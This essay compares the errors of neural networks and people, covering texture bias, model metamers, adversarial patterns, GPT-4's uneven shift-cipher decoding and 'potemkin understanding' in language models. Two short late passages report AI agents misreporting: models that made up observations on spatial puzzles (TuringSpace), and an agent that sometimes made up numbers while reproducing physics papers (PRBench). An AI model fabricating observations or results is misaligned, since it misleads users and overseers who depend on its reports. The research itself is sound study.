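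Some patterns that guide networks are visible to people, but people give them less weight. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. Four standard networks chose it between 17 and 43 per cent of the time, including ResNet-50 at 22 per cent.

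The training photographs explain much of this difference. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. Its five best guesses, out of a thousand categories, still included the right answer for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. A network trained on ImageNet therefore has little need to learn shapes.

The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It also classified most kinds of distorted images more accurately, though not blurred ones. Like the taxi networks, it learned what its examples required. The texture preference is evidence of how a given network will fail, but it is weak evidence for a different kind of understanding,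 since the same design can learn to rely on texture or shape.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Two lights with different wavelengths can look exactly the same colour to a person. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and adjusted an image of random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activity as the photograph at a chosen stage of the network. In the networks they studied, each stage receives only the output of earlier ones, so once the two images match closely at one stage, the later stages respond to them almost identically and the network classifies both as a dog.

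If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise the new image as a dog too. They often did when the metamers came from early stages. When the metamers came from the latest stages, people's choices among 16 categories were close to guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. This held for all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, including five that other researchers had trained on larger collections. The result was similar for two networks that recognise spoken words, which produced sounds that people could not identify as words.

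Changes to training or design made some metamers easier for people to recognise, but no network's metamers became as recognisable as ordinary images. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, and the metamers they failed on were usually ones that people could not recognise either. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch is specific to each network. If these networks do see in an alien way, they don't all seem to see in the same way, and knowing what one network misses will be of limited help in understanding another.

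### Lens flares and the colours birds see

A hidden pattern in Ilyas's experiment could be a shortcut, like the word "not" that BERT relied on, or a foreign insight, a real property of the object that people can't perceive. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that it could also be an artefact, something that arises from the interaction between the object and the instrument that records or processes it.

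His simplest example is a lens flare. The bright spots in a photograph taken facing the sun carry useful information about the light's direction and strength. But there are no such spots in the sky, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun. A neural network transforms an image many times before giving an answer, and these transformations could produce useful artefacts of their own.

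Buckner also describes a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no such auras anywhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but nobody would call the aura a feature of the forest.

A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact, though. Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may have strong contrasts that matter to a bird choosing a mate. Buckner accepts that networks might likewise detect real patterns that we cannot, perhaps including some that help them predict how proteins fold. Our sense of which things are similar presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors, so it may not pick out everything worth knowing.

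Because a useful pattern may be an artefact, success on new cases doesn't show whether a network has found a shortcut or a foreign insight. A lens flare will indicate the sun's position in every new photograph taken with the same lens. Suppose a network reliably detects a disease in thousands of new patients from a faint pattern in their hospital scans. The pattern might come from the diseased tissue or from the way one make of scanner processes images of that tissue. If it comes from the scanner, the network could fail when the hospital buys another make.

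An artefact can still be useful. A lens flare is good evidence of where the sun is for someone who knows how flares arise, but it will mislead someone who takes it for an object in the sky. Buckner therefore thinks that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose of the investigation.

### Telling an artefact from a discovery

Buckner suggests tracing such patterns to their origins. For example, early image-generating networks left faint checkerboards in their pictures, which engineers traced to the way the networks enlarged images. He also recommends testing patterns through interventions. Taking medicine for the aura would not change the forest, but if scientists could use a hidden pattern in a protein to make it fold in a chosen way, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was real.

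His other proposal is to look for the same pattern with many different methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear with the others. The results so far are mixed. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This suggests that different designs use similar hidden patterns, so the patterns are probably not artefacts of a single design.

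The patterns are less useful to networks trained by some methods than by others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made images that contained only non-robust features and used them to train networks in several ways. They measured each network's accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with ordinary images. On one collection, a network trained with labels reached 65 per cent. A network that learned without labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, reached 7 per cent, and one that learned to remove noise from pictures reached 14 per cent. With robust features, all three reached between 77 and 88 per cent.

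Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. By Buckner's test, this is evidence that the features are artefacts. It isn't decisive, because the features were extracted from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured that way of training. Networks that learn without labels could have their own hidden patterns.

### How far people share the machines' responses

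People are somewhat sensitive to the patterns that fool networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images, including some that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognisable, and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge what an image looks like much as people do but cannot separate this from what it is, whereas a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one.

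A later paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputes this. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, based on cues such as colour, when the other labels fit poorly. When the images and labels were better controlled, agreement fell almost to chance. Guessing a machine's answer is also a different task from naming an object, so even strong agreement would not show that people see what the network detects.

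Experiments that alter ordinary photographs avoid this problem. Buckner describes one by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, in which people who saw an altered picture of a cat only briefly often took it for a dog. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that subtle alterations sway people's judgements. Human vision apparently responds to some of the same information as the networks do. But the effect on people is slight, much weaker than the effect on a network that confidently calls an elephant a clock. For this part of vision, the difference between people and networks may be largely one of degree. The metamers are harder to explain this way, because people see almost nothing in them.

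### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Recent results on texture do not all agree. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks that also learned from language relied much more on shape. The test used small images, so its results may not apply to the largest current models. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks rely more on shape when their training imitates how human vision develops. Both papers support the earlier finding that training can change whether networks favour texture or shape.

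Other researchers question whether the original test measured a texture preference. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the repainted images kept the second picture's colours and parts of its outlines as well as its texture. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable shapes. If these criticisms are right, the test exaggerated the difference between people and networks, but they do not show how large the real difference is.

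The usual score has a further weakness. It is

shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

and leaves out every answer that matches neither. A network that gave 60 shape answers and 40 texture answers on Geirhos's 1,280 images would score 60 per cent, even though it had recognised nothing in 92 per cent of them.

A network and a person could both choose the shape 90 per cent of the time and still go wrong on entirely different images. The recent shifts towards shape therefore do not show whether newer vision models make the same mistakes as people. Finding out requires comparing their mistakes image by image.

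## Errors in decoding a simple cipher

Comparing two systems' mistakes can show how they differ, but only after the systems have made them. People who rely on an AI system want to know in advance where it will go wrong. We can often predict people's mistakes because we know what people find hard. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that what people find hard is a poor guide to a language model's mistakes, and that the task the model was trained on is a better one.

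### Predicting errors from the training task

They ask what problem shaped a system, and then work out which other problems it will handle badly. Biologists reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, do better in tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related bird that depends much less on buried food. The same reasoning explains some weaknesses. Human backs, for example, ache partly because our skeleton evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

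Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word in internet text, a task researchers call autoregression. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better at tasks that are common in such text than at equally simple tasks that are rare. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is.

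A shift cipher makes a good test because solving it does not depend on probability. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, S becomes F, and "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". Moving each letter back 13 places decodes the message. The same procedure works for any shift and any message, including nonsense.

Bayes' rule explains why probability might matter anyway. Given a coded message, the best guess at the original sentence is the one with the highest value of

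P(message | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor is the probability that a given sentence would produce the message. The second is how probable that sentence is before anyone sees the message. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so the second factor makes no difference.

Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly and has to decode the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their bjy?", which is "owl". The model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". If "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence, "owl" scores 0.9 (0.9 × 1) and "own" scores 10 (0.01 × 1,000), so the model answers "own". The formula describes the problem that a model has to solve, which is Marr's computational level. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate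 these two factors.

### GPT-4's uneven scores

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, then among the strongest models. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used a program to replace some words with unlikely ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffled the results to get the least probable set. When each letter was shifted 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

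The size of the shift made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the news sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It scored below 3 per cent on every shift except 1, 3 and 13. These three shifts are the most common in internet text. A shift of 1 is the obvious example for explaining ciphers, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The way text is split into tokens does not explain the failures, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of the 1,000 single-token words in a separate test.

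Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Task | Common or probable version | Accuracy | Rare or improbable version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a normal sentence | 97% | Answer is a shuffled sentence | 53% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

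Sorting numbers served as a check. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82 and 80 per cent accuracy.

When asked to count letters, GPT-4 correctly answered 30 for a list of 30, but also answered 30 for a list of 29. Its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text than with the number's size. For lists of words, the rank correlation was 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 for size. For lists of letters, it was 0.88 and 0.76.

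The most informative comparison is between encoding and decoding with a shift of 13, which are the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences correctly and encoded only 21 per cent. This makes sense for a system that favours probable text, because correct decoding produces ordinary English, while correct encoding produces gibberish.

### Wrong answers that read well

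The method also predicts some of the wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each news sentence to a similar-looking word that made little sense there, and encoded the result with a shift of 13. When GPT-4 decoded these sentences, it gave the original, plausible sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. It turned "otters" into "others" and "beige responsibility" into "big responsibility".

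With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 had barely learned, many answers had almost nothing to do with the message. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Based on the formula, this may be because the less a model has learned about the cipher, the more its answer depends on which text is probable regardless of the message.

A general preference for common words cannot explain every error. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language", although "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers, which seems to have affected the answer.

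Errors like these are hard to catch. A person who makes a mistake decoding by hand will probably produce a misspelled word, which a proofreader can see. When GPT-4 reported that some names "were changed for security reasons", nothing in the sentence showed that the original word was "chanted". GPT-4 could not warn its users either. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, the difficulty of 15 questions it had just got wrong, it rated every one 1.

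### Models trained to reason

In most of these tests, GPT-4 had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. When McCoy and colleagues prompted it to decode step by step, its accuracy rose, but it still did best on common shifts and probable sentences.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a harder test of their account, because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it many of the same tasks. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable. Both scores are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38.

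With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. The model formed 99.9 per cent of second-letter acronyms correctly, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4. Because scores this high could hide a remaining difference, McCoy and colleagues made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12, but only on the less probable sentences.

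Part of the effect had shifted from accuracy to the length of the reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it contained. The model used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. However, the number of tokens hardly differed for three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks.

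Writing out the steps does not remove the influence of probability, because each step is also text that the model has to predict. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examined this with single coded words, such as "FDW" for "CAT". McCoy and colleagues cite it as evidence that models remain sensitive to probability while they reason step by step.

### Nonsense words and later models

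Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original sentences on 2026 models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports the closest later test, which used both English and invented words. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason in the way o1 was, decoded all the English texts with a shift of 3 and 68 per cent with a shift of 9. For invented words, it decoded 28 per cent with a shift of 3 and 32 per cent with a shift of 9.

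GPT-4o's encoding results are harder to explain by the probability of the answer. With a shift of 3, it correctly encoded 64 per cent of the English texts but only 4 per cent of the invented ones, although the right answer is gibberish in both cases. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the coded forms of ordinary words. If so, it had learned associations for particular words rather than how the cipher works.

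Musawi and Lu also tried two early reasoning models on invented words. QwQ-32B often expressed doubt about its decoded text because it wasn't English, and kept checking until it ran out of tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which they could test on only one text, expressed similar doubts but decoded it correctly. It then made errors of one or two letters in all five attempts to encode the same text, such as writing "udnler copthz" instead of "udnler coptzh". The wrong answer is hardly more probable than the right one, so this looks more like an ordinary slip.

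*CipherBank* (2025), a broader test, shows that reasoning models could still be much better at some ciphers than others. On one set of texts, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 21 per cent over nine ciphers, compared with 5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. R1's scores ranged from 68 per cent on one cipher to zero on two others. Some of the ciphers may be harder, since they need different procedures. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) found that frontier models reason accurately in well-known ciphers but still struggle in lesser-known ones, and that accuracy correlated with how common each cipher is in training text.

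A system that can run programs may avoid the problem. When Musawi and Lu ran the programs GPT-4o wrote for the cipher, they all worked, even though the model's own answers were often wrong. Whether a system can decode a rare shift therefore depends on whether we count a way to run the program as part of it.

### Do models and people find the same problems hard?

If reasoning models now show difficulty partly through the length of their reasoning, researchers can compare that length with the time people take. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes earlier research that did this for seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and logic. The model also reasoned longer on problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.89.

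Longer questions take longer to read, which could produce some of this agreement. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) corrected for question length in problems about choosing the best explanation and still found a clear correlation for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested that model and a smaller version at three reasoning-effort settings. The match with human response times was nearly the same at all three, which they take as a sign that the match comes from training.

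These results count against the idea that models have an entirely foreign sense of what is hard. They are much weaker evidence about how models solve the problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* points out that two systems with different inner workings can distribute their effort similarly because both have adapted to the same tasks. Almost any solver takes longer on a problem with six steps than on one with two.

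Length is also a rough measure of difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 wrote at excessive length even on seemingly simple tasks, and that its correct chains of reasoning tended to be shorter than incorrect ones. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) argues that people and reasoning models spend their effort differently, with people giving up where models carry on. QwQ-32B's endless checking of nonsense words would fit that description.

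### A difference of size or of pattern

People are sensitive to probability too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They expect people decoding the altered sentences to sometimes write "own" for "owl" as well. They guess that people share most of the effects they found, but to a lesser degree. They treat this as an open question because they did not test anyone, though they still recommend treating language models as a distinct type of system.

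GPT-4's preference for probable answers is weak evidence that its understanding is different in kind. Anyone unsure of the evidence does well to rely on what they expect, as a person reading a smudged message would. GPT-4's case is odd because the message was clear and the uncertainty came from its poor grasp of the alphabet shift. A person with the alphabet written on paper would have very little such uncertainty, but this seems to be a difference of degree.

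GPT-4 scored 82, 2 and 76 per cent on shifts of 1, 2 and 3, which differs in pattern from how people perform. It is hard to imagine a person who can decode the first and third but not the second. Judged by the tests for a shared kind of understanding, GPT-4 lacked an ability that accompanies the others in people, and a teacher's usual inference from success on one shift to success on the next would have been wrong.

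The scores look jagged, to use Nguyen's word, only because we order the tasks by how hard people find them. If we order the tasks by how common they are in text, the scores form a much smoother curve. This shows that the scores have an orderly cause, but the cause need not be a separate form of understanding. A tourist who has memorised twenty Portuguese phrases will also do well on common sentences and badly on rare ones, and we would say that the tourist doesn't know Portuguese. The one-concept view can similarly explain GPT-4's results on rare shifts as a failure to learn the cipher.

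The o1 results support this reading. The difference in pattern shrank most once a model could carry out the procedure step by step, while the preference for probable answers, which people share, remained large. If GPT-4's profile had come from a stable organisation of its own, we would expect a more capable model to have kept more of it.

### How well each view predicted the errors

For GPT-4, small shifts were not easier than large ones, and encoding was harder than decoding. Someone who treated the model as a weak human would have expected small shifts to be easier, and encoding to be at least as easy as decoding because people recite the alphabet forwards. The same approach gave better predictions for counting, where longer lists were harder, and has given better ones still for how long reasoning models spend on a problem.

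The view that models only retrieve stored text predicted that GPT-4's accuracy would collapse on rare shifts. On that view, o1's score of 99.9 per cent on second-letter acronyms is surprising unless OpenAI trained the model on that task, which outsiders cannot check.

McCoy's method has the best record of the three on these tasks. It correctly predicted which of two similar problems would be harder for GPT-4, and often which wrong answer GPT-4 would give. It did not explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift. Its predictions about the probability of the question were less successful, and GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters. The method also predicts only which problem is harder, not by how much, so it could not have predicted how far o1 would close the gap on rare tasks.

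*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also suggests that the explanation lies in training. The type of training accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in success among 19 open models, and adding model size raised this only to 89 per cent. But the amount the models wrote also differed across the three types of training. Two of the groups had no special training in reasoning, yet one had to answer with a single token while the other wrote up to 500 tokens of working. Part of the difference in success may therefore come from the working rather than the training.

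This record supports the different-kind view less than it may seem to. One can predict a system's errors from what shaped it without deciding whether it understands, just as one can predict back pain from what shaped the human body. Users can still apply the method by checking whether the task or the right answer would be unusual in ordinary text. For example, a model asked to copy out a contract might "correct" a clause that departs from the standard wording, which could be costly if no one notices.

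## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

A language model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly said that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme.

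Mancoridis and colleagues give other examples from the same model. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then suggested 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. It defined a haiku as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but then completed the first line "___ man" with "Old".

### Why a short exam works for people

No examiner can ask about every possible haiku, but a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Suppose everyone who misunderstands them believes either that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables or that any three short lines will do. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would catch either mistake, since anyone who makes one of them will say yes. A machine could answer no and still accept poems with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables, a mistake the examiner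 had no reason to test for.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives each relevant piece of text *x* the value 1 if *x* is a valid definition or example and 0 if it is not. Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any human interpretation with

*f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*

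must be *c* itself. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in *S* correctly but its interpretation is not *c*. The name comes from the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a machine if the machine can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do. If the machine can misunderstand it in other ways, the exam shows less. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95 per cent on similar ones, but that score doesn't show how well it will do on other tasks, such as writing the poem.

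### How often models misapply what they can define

To measure the problem, Mancoridis and colleagues used each concept's definition as its keystone. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice), and 11 psychological biases, such as continuing a project because of what one has already spent on it.

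For each concept, the models had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it became genuine or stopped being so. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly.

The models gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. They then got 40 per cent of the generating tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks wrong. For classifying, the published rate is 0.55, but the researchers doubled it so that 1 would represent guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. Averaging the seven models' results, without the doubling, gives these error rates for each subject:

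| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of these errors may have little to do with the concepts. The game theory tasks required payoff tables that met several conditions at once, often including that every number be different. A model could understand the concept and still fail by repeating a number. Each model also produced only one example per concept, so its score for generating game theory examples is based on nine answers at most. For the biases, models classified posts from a Reddit forum, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the "errors" could be reasonable disagreements.

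Asking only for a definition may also be too easy a test. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore added classification questions to the test and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more. The success rate rose from 19 per cent with the definition alone to 40 per cent with four extra questions, which they call a modest gain. But if success means getting all ten right, a model that answers each question correctly 85 per cent of the time would succeed only about one time in five. If errors were equally likely everywhere, the extra questions would also have made no difference. The rise suggests that success on some questions about a concept predicts success on others, as it does in people, although differences between the models could also have contributed.

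### Do models agree with themselves?

A model that misapplies a concept might have an unusual but consistent idea of it, or no consistent idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each of its own answers was an example of the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, might give "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds, and then answer that they are not one.

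GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. On game theory, Claude did no better than guessing. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, each contradicted themselves in only about 2 per cent of cases.

GPT-4o's frequent contradictions suggest that it often had no single idea of a slant rhyme, even an unusual one. This matters for the different-kind view because a consistent but unusual idea would have been a candidate for an alien concept. The contradictions also fit poorly with the formal definition, which assigns each model one interpretation.

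DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but still got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong. If those errors follow a rule, it might be one that no person would adopt, or an ordinary misconception of the sort that students have. We can't tell which from the error rate alone.

A second test ranked the models differently. The researchers took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write and answer related questions. The model deliberately added a subtle error to some of its answers and then graded the full set. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. Across the nine models, about 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones. The figure for Gemini 2.0 was 43 per cent, although it had contradicted itself in fewer than 5 per cent of cases on the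 first test.

Mancoridis and colleagues regard the second result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because an error goes unnoticed if the model makes it in both its answer and its grade. The result is a lower bound only if every slip counts as a misunderstanding. A grader that approved everything would miss every planted error and be wrong half the time, so Gemini's high figure may partly reflect trouble spotting subtle mistakes.

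### An illusion or a lack of control

Mancoridis and colleagues call what they found an "illusion of understanding", which fits the negative one-concept view. They also write that models may comprehend concepts "in fundamentally different ways than humans", a separate claim that fits the different-kind view.

Queloz and Beckmann object to the first claim. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and recognised that its own words broke it, so there was something behind the façade. In their view, the knowledge may have been present without controlling what the model wrote. They accept that the conversation cannot show whether this is so, because at least four different causes would produce the same bad rhyme:

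| Cause | What happens as the model writes the third line |
|---|---|
| Absent | No part of the network can supply a rhyme for "out" |
| Unused | A circuit that could supply one stays inactive |
| Misapplied | The circuit is active but looks for a rhyme with the wrong line |
| Overridden | The circuit favours a word such as "shout", but other influences favour "soft" more strongly |

Research on syllogisms provides an example of overriding. Queloz and Beckmann report that Kim and colleagues (2025) and Valentino and colleagues (2026) found a circuit that correctly judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Other parts of the network respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can outweigh this circuit. The model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a similar, equally valid argument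 that all apples are fruits. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model cannot follow the logic.

The first argument concludes something about "some" apples and the second about "all" of them, which may affect how easy they are to judge. Interventions give stronger evidence. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Rai and colleagues (2025) examined models that failed to balance brackets. Strengthening the models' reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. Strengthening existing signals could hardly have improved the models so much if they had lacked the ability.

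Overriding sometimes seems to be visible in a model's written reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested reasoning models on interactive spatial puzzles. In one puzzle, a model calculated where a falling block would land and stated this as its conclusion, but submitted the square it had chosen at the start. In 36 attempts, models worked out the correct solution but rejected it, and in 86 per cent of these they made up an observation. However, written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what happens inside a model, as Claude's account of how it adds numbers shows.

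When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for possible rhyme words active before the model began the second line. This suggests that knowledge of rhyme guides the writing in at least one model. No comparable trace exists for GPT-4o's rhyme. GPT-4o may have lacked such a mechanism or failed to use it here.

The remedy depends on why the model misapplies the concept. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a model without the ability needs more basic training, while one that has it but doesn't use it properly may need only further training in when to apply it. A model may also need more room to reason before it answers. Users can ask a model to check its own work, which can help when it judges better than it writes, as it did with "out" and "soft". Such checks can also produce false alarms, as they did with the third cousins.

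### People who know a rule and break it

The formal argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If some people can define a haiku but not recognise one, the definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same does not have potemkin understanding in the formal sense.

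Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on their tasks. Instead, they give selected examples of mistakes that people who understand the concepts would not make. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people would make fewer errors than the models. But it halves all three of the models' error rates, although the researchers had doubled only one, so it understates the other two.

Psychologists have long distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. As *InvestPhilBench* (2026) explains, John Anderson's 1983 theory treats the first as stored facts and the second as if-then rules that people build up through practice. A learner driver who can recite when to change gear but stalls the car is still building those rules.

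Young children provide a closer parallel. In an experiment that Philip Zelazo and colleagues published in 1996, three-year-olds were asked to sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then by another, such as shape. Most kept sorting by the old rule, even though they could answer questions about the new one correctly. Adults also let plausibility affect their judgement of syllogisms, much as the language models do.

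The opposite gap is also common. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who found that people think they understand devices such as zips until they have to explain them. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models reverse the usual order of competence before comprehension, and that they explain and execute through separate, uncoordinated pathways. The reversal is not unique to models, since anyone who learns chess or a foreign grammar from a book also starts with the explanation. Separate pathways, if models have them, would be a more important difference.

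An experiment on the haiku could test whether a model relies on different mechanisms to define a concept and to apply it. A person who comes to believe that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will start to write 5-8-5 poems and accept them as haiku. Researchers could intervene on a model so that it defines a haiku as 5-8-5, then look at the poems it writes. If it continued to write 5-7-5 poems, its definition and its writing would depend on different mechanisms. The same result across many concepts would be good evidence that defining a concept and applying it do not occur together in the model for the reason they do in people.

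An adult who writes a false rhyme will usually notice it on rereading, and practice makes such mistakes rarer. The case for a difference of kind would be stronger if a model kept misapplying concepts it could define, despite practice, reminders and extra time, and if people found those concepts easy to use. Without results from people on the same tasks, it is hard to say whether models fail in this way.

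### Does the gap close in newer models?

There seems to be no published rerun of the original benchmark on the leading models of 2026. The closest later study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), tested whether each of ten models gave consistent answers about 491 concepts. It still found failures, including one by Google's Gemini 2.5, and consistency varied with the model and the type of test.

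Some results suggest that the gap narrows as models improve. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on problems about competition between firms in different locations. Averaged over five versions of the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini each stated the right principle about 27 per cent of the time, but GPT-4.1-mini acted correctly in less than 1 per cent of cases and GPT-5-mini in about 15 per cent. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) gave two models the same written procedures for scientific problems. The model with 27 billion parameters solved more problems with them than without them, while the model with 9 billion showed no corresponding gain. At least in these cases, the ability to apply a principle or procedure seems to be partly a matter of degree.

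The gap persists in harder work. *PRBench* (2026) found that an AI agent reproducing physics papers often showed a strong grasp of the method and wrote complete-looking code, but did not get the right numbers and sometimes made them up. People also find it much easier to follow a paper than to reproduce it, so this failure is weaker evidence of a nonhuman gap than the bad rhyme.

Models may not have mastered definitions either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models knew a great deal about software engineering terms but could not reliably judge definitions of them, and sometimes rejected correct ones. Reciting a definition and recognising a correct one are evidently separate abilities too.

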